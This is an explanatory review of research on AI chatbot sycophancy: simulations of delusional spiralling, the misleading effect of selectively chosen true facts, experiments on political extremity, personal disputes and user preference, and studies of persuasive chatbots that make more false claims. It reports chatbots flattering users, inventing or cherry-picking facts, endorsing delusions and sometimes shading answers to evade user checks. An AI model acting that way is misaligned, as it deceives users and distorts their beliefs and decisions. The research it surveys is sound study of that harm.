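In each round, the chatbot uses one of two strategies. Under the impartial strategy, it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic strategy, it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not it is true. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot uses the sycophantic strategy in a given round. The chatbot never tries to steer the user towards a particular answer.

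Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as reaching at least 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1.

### How identical users end up in opposite camps

The first simulated user naively assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. This user thinks a claim supporting the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is not (3/5 against 2/5). Each such claim therefore multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each claim supporting the truth divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the user needs twelve more confirmations than contradictions to be 99% sure of the falsehood, which means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven give 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, and twelve give about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

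An impartial chatbot supports the falsehood in only 40% of rounds, so claims for it very rarely outnumber claims against it by twelve. A sycophantic chatbot changes its claims as the user's belief changes. The table gives the chance that the next claim supports the falsehood, given how confident the user already is in it. The last column, calculated from the model's settings, gives the chance that an undecided user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers this chance only slightly.

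| Chatbot | User 10% sure | User 50% sure | User 90% sure | Ever 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 21% | 40% | 59% | 15% |
| Always sycophantic, may invent facts | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The simulated rate of catastrophic spirals rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. It reached 50% at π = 1 because the chatbot's claims then have no connection to the truth, and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Chandra and colleagues say the outcome depends on the opinion the user happens to voice first. This is roughly right, because the chatbot's first reply raises the user's confidence in that opinion to 60%, and the user then has about a 74% chance of ending up certain of it.

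Users who start with the same belief and reason in the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions. In ten sample conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood. Existing differences also grow. If users in one group began 60% sure of the falsehood and users in another began 40% sure, an always-sycophantic chatbot that could invent facts would make about 74% of the first group and 26% of the second certain of the falsehood.

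A chatbot that made up claims at random, ignoring the user's opinion, would still lead about 23% of naive users into a catastrophic spiral within 100 rounds. The sycophantic chatbot produced significantly more spirals at every value of π above zero, because each invented claim made the user more likely to ask for another like it.

### Misleading people with true facts

Chandra and colleagues next barred the chatbot from inventing anything, but it could still choose which of its two facts to mention. Suppose one day's news includes a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. An agreeable chatbot would tell a user who fears vaccines only about the allergic reaction.

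When the user voices a false hunch, this chatbot can confirm it unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It can therefore confirm a false hunch 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot, and a true hunch 84% of the time. For an undecided user, who voices each opinion equally often, the two biases cancel out, and 40% of the facts the user hears are misleading, the same share as with an impartial chatbot.

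Once a user is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, most of the facts they hear will support it. Hearing just three more misleading facts than accurate ones takes an undecided user past that level, to 77%. In the simulations, spirals were less common than when the chatbot could invent facts, but significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1.

This matters for chatbots that search the web and cite their sources, because what they select can be misleading even when every citation is genuine. A user would have to look for what the chatbot left out, since checking each claim against its source would not reveal the problem.

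### When the user knows about sycophancy

Warning users is another obvious remedy. But Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chatbot convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery, both kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. To test whether this had to be a failure of reasoning, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how the sycophantic strategy works but not how often the chatbot uses it (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about π and the disputed question together.

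The warning helped a great deal. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, notes that the chart of spiral rates for warned users goes up only to 1.5%, compared with 60% on the chart for naive users. The rate for warned users was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because a chatbot that agrees with almost everything is easy to recognise. But users who recognise it have no reliable source left, so their belief stays close to 50%.

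When the chatbot had to be factual and the user was warned, spirals were rarer than for naive users but significantly more common than the baseline once π reached 0.2. Warned users were more vulnerable to the factual chatbot than to the one that could invent facts, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects true facts.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under Bayes' rule, if users start undecided and understand their source correctly, at most one in 99 can ever become 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the values of π they thought possible. With 10,000 conversations per setting, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant. The naive user's much higher rates depend on a serious mistake: complete certainty that the chatbot is impartial. Evidence cannot correct this mistake, because Bayes'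 rule never raises a probability from zero.

### Evidence that assumes the user is right

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths model a chatbot whose examples would be typical if the user's guess were correct. The user assumes these examples show how the world really is. This kind of sycophancy is subtler than looking for the most flattering evidence.

Suppose a user is 70% sure of rule A and 30% sure of rule B. Examples are red 60% of the time under A and 40% of the time under B. The user names A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the chatbot draws an example from the rule named, so the example is red 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. A red example raises the user's confidence in A to 77.8%, and a non-red example lowers it to 60.9%. The user's average confidence in A after one example is 0.54 × 77.8% + 0.46 × 60.9% = 70%,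 the same as before.

Averaged over many users, the conversation brings beliefs no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more certain. In the long run, about 70% of these users will be sure of A and 30% sure of B, whichever rule is correct. An unbiased chatbot would have led nearly all of them to the correct rule.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right, from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence before the next round.

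The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming version might offer 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14. Another version took sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions for choosing sequences.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
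| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most still failed, but they became less confident in their wrong answers. People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, even though hardly any of them found the rule.

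The effect on confidence is a firmer result than the fivefold gap in discovery, which came from a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating. Counting that share as failures would reduce the group's discovery rate to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's. The planned comparison of confirming and disconfirming sequences found no significant difference in discovery. A sequence such as 2-8-14 may not help much, because it rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increases by a constant amount".

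Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved like the confirming one. That is plausible, but their equivalence test allowed the discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either rate. A fifth version, told to praise people enthusiastically but given no instructions on choosing sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have caused the default chatbot's poor result, and the choice of examples is a more likely explanation. The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so people might respond differently when a chatbot supports a political or personal belief.

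### How much depends on the assumptions

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's starting belief matters most. They report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers spiral rates without changing the pattern between conditions, but the pattern can't stay the same for every starting point. A user who begins 95% sure of the truth needs 19 net confirmations of the falsehood to become 99% sure of it. With an impartial chatbot, about one such user in 2,200 would ever become that sure. With a factual chatbot that is always sycophantic, fewer than one in 10,000 would, because the chatbot mostly confirms the truth the user already believes.

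So sycophancy protects people who are nearly right and endangers those who are undecided or already wrong. The model fits an open question better than a belief such as living in a false universe, which few people would initially give a 50% chance. It also allows only two answers, so it can't represent how a real conversation can introduce a third possibility or move in small steps from a reasonable idea to an absurd one.

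A realistic value for π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues as evidence for a range of 50–70%. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but the chatbots abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. For a chatbot that can invent facts, the model's settings imply that about 36% of naive users would spiral at π = 0.6, but only about 5% at π = 0.15.

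π is also unlikely to stay fixed. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5 on ChatGPT's website. Conversations with nearly the same overall level of harmful behaviour also differed widely in how the behaviour changed from turn to turn.

The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest statement, so it would support a moment of doubt as readily as a delusion. Real chatbots also tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The chatbots' earlier delusional messages helped to predict the users' later ones, even after the researchers accounted for the users' own history. But the chatbots' earlier messages had the strongest influence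 on their own later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's message would endorse a delusion, and it halved after about two and a half of the chatbot's turns. This could make real spirals harder to escape than simulated ones, although statistical prediction doesn't prove cause.

### Other sources of information

In both main models, all new evidence comes from the chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add evidence that can pull the user back. They measure belief by H, the natural logarithm of the odds of the false view, so H = 0 means 50%. If the user has no natural tilt towards either view, then

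rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh H − e

Here *a* is the strength of the chatbot's echoing multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, *r* is the user's tendency to drift back to an undecided position, and *e* is the strength of the evidence for the truth. Sinh H is (eᴴ − e⁻ᴴ)/2, where *e* is the constant of about 2.718 rather than the strength of the evidence.

With no evidence, opinion splits into two stable camps only if *a* exceeds 2*r*. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 1, so everyone returns to 50% at *a* = 0.8, but users settle at about 10% or 90% confidence in the false view at *a* = 2. Evidence stronger than about 0.9 eliminates the false camp at *a* = 2. The evidence in this model reaches the user through sources the chatbot retrieves, so a chatbot that picks sources to suit the user would strengthen the loop instead. Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities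 from real people.

Users can also check answers elsewhere, but this may not discourage sycophancy if they check only the answers that surprise them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics in its advertising. A well-informed chatbot gives answers further from what the user already thinks, because it has better evidence. Suppose the user expects a figure of 0 and the evidence suggests 10. A very reliable chatbot might answer 9, while a less reliable one, if honest, might answer 6.

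If users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best to exaggerate the 6 towards 9, the opposite of sycophancy. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, it does best to move some answers towards 0, where fewer people will catch its mistakes. The model treats users' checking habits as fixed, and it is unknown whether any company reasons this way. Still, the model implies that it would help if users checked some welcome answers as well as the unwelcome ones.

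### What this means for real users

The models show that a mistaken assumption about where the evidence comes from can be enough to cause delusional spiralling, even without stupidity or wishful thinking. Chandra and colleagues also call their ideal user an upper bound on how well people could resist spiralling, but that holds only for someone who starts with the same belief and learns from the chatbot alone. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot reasons less well than the ideal user but will never spiral.

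Chat logs show that the behaviour in the models also occurs in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses conversations shared by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. But the study had no comparison group of people who received similar flattery and kept their judgement, so the logs can't show how often sycophancy leads to delusion.

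*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) suggests that most people resist being pushed further toward their own view by an agreeable chatbot, at least briefly. In the experiment, 1,500 people were given everyday decisions, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, and asked which way they leaned before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. A chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic removed most of this convergence but did not push people significantly further apart.

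Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as Chandra and colleagues' warned user does. If people know that a chatbot usually adds a point in their favour, they can subtract it and still learn from the rest. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation. But the participants had short conversations about separate tasks, and the models predict the greatest danger when someone returns to the same belief for dozens of rounds.

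## Experiments with chatbots that agree with people

Researchers have tested the effects of sycophancy by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. Several experiments found that a few minutes with a flattering chatbot left people slightly more certain of their opinions, or more convinced that they were right in a quarrel. How large the effect looks, and whether there is one at all, depends on what the researchers compared the flattering chatbot with. Some used a chat about an unrelated subject, and others used a neutral chatbot or one instructed to criticise.

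### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, including similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control, and to question another group's views and open them up to alternatives. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation.

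The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three more subjects: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The study's current abstract reports that disagreement reduced both extremity and certainty. Some press reports of an early version said it did not reduce extremity, though Iyer's account from October 2025 already included that reduction.

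These changes are small. If the four users at −3, −1, +1 and +3 on the scale from −5 to +5 each moved outwards by about 0.13 points (2.68% of the distance from the midpoint to the end), the variance would rise from 5 to about 5.6. That would be real polarisation, but hard to notice after one conversation. The before-and-after design can't show whether the effect would grow with further conversations or fade within days.

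GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. The results therefore show what a chatbot can do when told to flatter, but are weaker evidence about normal use.

Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. A company that asked users whether its chatbot was politically fair could therefore get reassuring answers just because the chatbot agreed with everyone.

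### One-sided facts and validation

A flattering answer usually tells users that they are right and gives them reasons to think so. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). They created sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots that either gave facts or gave none.

If a user supports stricter gun laws, a sycophantic chatbot that gives no facts might reply that the position is thoughtful and that the user clearly cares about other people. One that gives facts might also cite figures on gun deaths in states with looser laws and leave out any study that found no effect.

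People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot that gave facts ended up with more extreme opinions than those who talked to the disagreeable one that gave facts. When the chatbots gave no facts, neither group ended up significantly more extreme than the other. People's enjoyment depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them. So the part of sycophancy that people enjoy is largely separate from the part that changes their opinions.

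This fits the argument explanation of group polarisation, in which people become more extreme because they hear new reasons for their own side. It also fits the results of Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, where the choice of examples appeared to matter more than praise. A developer who removed only the compliments would make the chatbot less pleasant and might not reduce its influence on people's opinions.

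However, comparing sycophantic facts with disagreeable facts does not show how much of the difference came from one chatbot making people's views more extreme and how much from the other making them more moderate. Also, if the researchers divided participants evenly among four chatbots and a control group, each group had about 240 people, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment may therefore have missed a weak effect of praise alone.

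### A chatbot that failed to strengthen opinions

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people. The researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen a participant's stated view, weaken it, or talk about something non-political. Attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

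A conference abstract by Sevi and Mekik, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points, that each conversation lasted three rounds, and that 1,293 people took part in both waves of the survey. If the experiment is the same, the evidence that the effect lasted comes from about two-thirds of the original sample.

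| | Rathje and colleagues | *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agreeing chatbot | Validate and affirm the user's view | Strengthen the user's view |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | GPT-4 |
| Topics | Gun control, abortion, immigration, healthcare | Immigration, housing, economic policy and others |
| Measure | Extremity and certainty | Confidence |
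| Control group | Chat about pets | Non-political chat |
| Effect of agreement | Certainty up by about 4 points | No detectable increase |
| Effect of disagreement | Extremity and certainty down | Confidence down by about 4 points |

The control groups were much alike, so they can't explain the conflicting results. The measures don't explain them well either, because certainty and confidence are nearly the same thing. Differences in topic may have contributed, but both teams included immigration.

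The models and their instructions are more likely causes. If one-sided facts make people more extreme, an agreeing chatbot has to offer facts the user doesn't already know to have that effect. GPT-4 was the oldest of these models, and in three rounds it may mostly have repeated what participants already believed. A ceiling effect is another possible cause, since someone who is 90% confident can rise by at most 10 points but fall by as many as 90. But people also tend to feel strongly about guns and abortion, so a ceiling should have limited the increase in Rathje and colleagues' experiments too.

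The clash may also be smaller than the title of the GPT-4 paper suggests. Failing to detect an increase does not show that there was none, and Sevi and Mekik write only that GPT-4 "more reliably" reduced confidence than strengthened it. In another experiment, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, American voters who talked to a chatbot that supported their own presidential candidate became firmer in their preference. Together, the experiments suggest that agreement can strengthen political opinions, but less reliably than disagreement can weaken them.

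### When people have no firm opinion yet

Many of the topics people ask about are less familiar than gun control. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) used ranked-choice voting as its topic. In this system, voters put the candidates in order. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, the last-placed candidate drops out and that candidate's votes pass to the voters' next choices. The researchers created four versions by varying whether the information people received favoured or opposed the system and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic.

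The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting. The sycophantic tone had a smaller but statistically significant effect of its own. Information mattered more than tone, as in the results on facts and validation, although here flattery did make some difference. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either the slant or the tone.

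People who thought of machines as inherently accurate and objective were more susceptible to the slanted information. Those who already trusted AI were less susceptible, which is harder to explain. Perhaps they used chatbots more and had learned to allow for the technology's faults.

Everyone in each group received the same slant, whatever their initial hunch. A chatbot that adapted its facts to each person's hunch could divide people as well as form their opinions.

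### How often models take the user's side in a quarrel

Personal advice gives a chatbot more chances to flatter than politics does, because the user is asking about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*, first measured what 11 models write. They used three sets of text:

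- 3,027 requests for advice, with answers from people
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of answers that took a clear position. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases, against 0% for people, and on the harmful actions they did so in 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) describes models as "twice as likely" to endorse the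 user, but applies this to the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen posts that readers condemned.

The rates also leave out every answer that did not clearly endorse or reject the user's action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice were clear enough to count. If 87% of those were endorsements, they made up about a quarter of all its answers. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which gives more detail on methods, models still endorsed users much more often than people did when endorsements were counted in other ways. For the Reddit posts, the researchers allowed only a verdict for or against the writer, so a model could not say that both sides had a point.

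The researchers tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025. Developers have since released several generations of newer models, so the 49% figure applies to the chatbots of that time.

### What the user's side of the story does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on 2,405 people in three experiments. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, where readers had found the writer at fault, and then read a reply that sided with either the writer or the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair matters.

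| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Each figure is the difference between people who received the sycophantic reply and people who received the critical one. When people discussed their own lives, the effects were at most about half as large as in the experiment on style. These people may have known their own conflicts too well for one conversation to change their views as much.

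Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages, and those who had read the sycophantic reply did so in 50%. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody had to send the message.

Two obvious remedies did not help. A cool, machine-like style had no significant effect on people's judgments, so a friendly manner did not explain the influence. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more, and many people described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or honest.

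One possible explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and suggested considering that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. A chatbot discussing politics can draw on its training or the web for facts about both sides, but in a quarrel nearly all the facts come from the user. Even a chatbot that isn't sycophantic therefore starts from a one-sided account, and asking the user what the other person would say may be its only way to correct for that.

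The comparison with a critical chatbot is the main weakness. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. If people would have rated themselves 4 out of 7 without a chatbot, a one-point gap could mean either that approval raised the rating to 5 or that condemnation lowered it to 3. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly object that the design does not identify the effect of consulting an AI. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

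It is also unclear how many people in the live chats had been in the wrong, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. Some participants who felt less inclined to apologise after the sycophantic chat may not have owed an apology.

A later experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whose team included Cheng and Lee, points to the same weakness. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral one. This doesn't directly contradict the *Science* result, because blaming someone else is not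 quite the same as feeling in the right. But the two results suggest that a good part of the difference in the *Science* experiments came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants talked every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about topics such as relationships, careers and habits, while a control group used no chatbot. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

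By the end of the experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) than that of people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD), but they did not spend less time with other people.

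The researchers link the fall in satisfaction to a comparison that users may unintentionally make between the chatbot and other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

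Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot became no less intellectually humble and no more certain of their perspectives than users of the neutral one. They also did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after a single conversation. The different topics or the comparison with a neutral chatbot may explain this. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly, so there was no sign of the runaway confidence seen in mathematical models of delusional spiralling. But three weeks of assigned conversations on changing topics, with no memory between them, is a mild test. Someone who returns every night to the same grievance, with a chatbot that remembers it, might respond differently.

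### How much flattery people want

In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

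Other results suggest that people dislike criticism more than they want extra praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one put accuracy before agreement.

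| Study | Versions compared | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic, disagreeable | Sycophantic |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving, disapproving | Approving: quality rated 9–15% higher, and 13% more willing to use it again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Sycophantic, chosen by 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Default, two sycophantic, objective | Objective rated less respectful and satisfying; no significant difference among the rest |
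| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default, more sycophantic | Default: more useful and more enjoyable |

All five results are consistent with approval rising as a chatbot moves from criticism towards the ordinary politeness of a commercial product, then levelling off or falling beyond that point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give users close to the amount of validation they like best. They also found weak evidence that participants were less willing to use the more sycophantic version again.

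If this account is right, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots more flattering, and some reason not to make them less so. Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with the objective version than with the default, even though it gave in less often when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version held to the right answer on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the default.

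### Instructed flattery and ordinary chatbots

Most of these experiments used a system prompt to make the chatbot sycophantic, so their relevance depends on how closely the prompted chatbot resembled the products people use. The degree of resemblance differs between personal disputes and politics.

Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions in personal disputes about as often as leading commercial models did in 2025. No chatbot on the market resembled their disapproving version.

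Instructions to flatter made the chatbot much more sycophantic than usual on opinions and everyday decisions. In a test of whether a model agrees with the user's stated view, Naveed and Fain's default version agreed 71.7% of the time, about halfway between the objective version (54.8%) and the most sycophantic version (89.5%). When a user who was wrong put pressure on the chatbot, the most sycophantic version kept to the right answer on 8.7% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the default.

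Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar gap between their default chatbot and a more sycophantic version. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the side the user leaned towards, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. They then sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The default chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of these models, while the more sycophantic version was well above it. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

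None of the experiments that tested the ordinary level of sycophancy against a suitable control group found that it made people's opinions or decisions more extreme. In Rathje and colleagues' work, GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82.3% thought that people would move further apart.

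The content of the conversations helps to explain why, since people converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Using the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer. A chatbot that flatters someone throughout a conversation can still mention a fact they had overlooked, and the experiments on facts and validation suggest that such facts influence people more than the flattery does.

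Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four chatbot versions in how often people changed their opinions. With only about 50 people for each version, they could have missed a moderate effect. However, people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who talked to the default one. Making a chatbot less sycophantic than today's products may therefore change users' certainty more than making it somewhat more sycophantic.

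## Experiments with chatbots that argue or mediate

Chatbots change opinions more when they argue for a position than when they flatter the user. In large experiments, about ten minutes of argument moved people's answers by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, though most of the change faded within months. Some researchers have used this persuasiveness to reduce division by having a chatbot present the other side's case or help opponents talk to each other. A design that reduces one kind of polarisation can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

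### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to the average shift in opinion.

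| Change | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| A 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of a 2024 version of similar size | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

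Training and prompting therefore mattered more than size, and personalisation mattered least. The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict how far each draft reply would change the user's view, then used it to choose which reply to send. This made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading company's best model. Simply telling a model to persuade worked better than some techniques from psychology, such as moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

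The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than any psychological technique did. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22.5 claims per conversation and shift opinion by 15.9 points. The averages were 5.6 claims and 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

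Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, saying that a model short of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws". The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more.

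### Voters, campaign adverts and expert debaters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Science in Poland, a news service, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives the second figure as 1.51 points.

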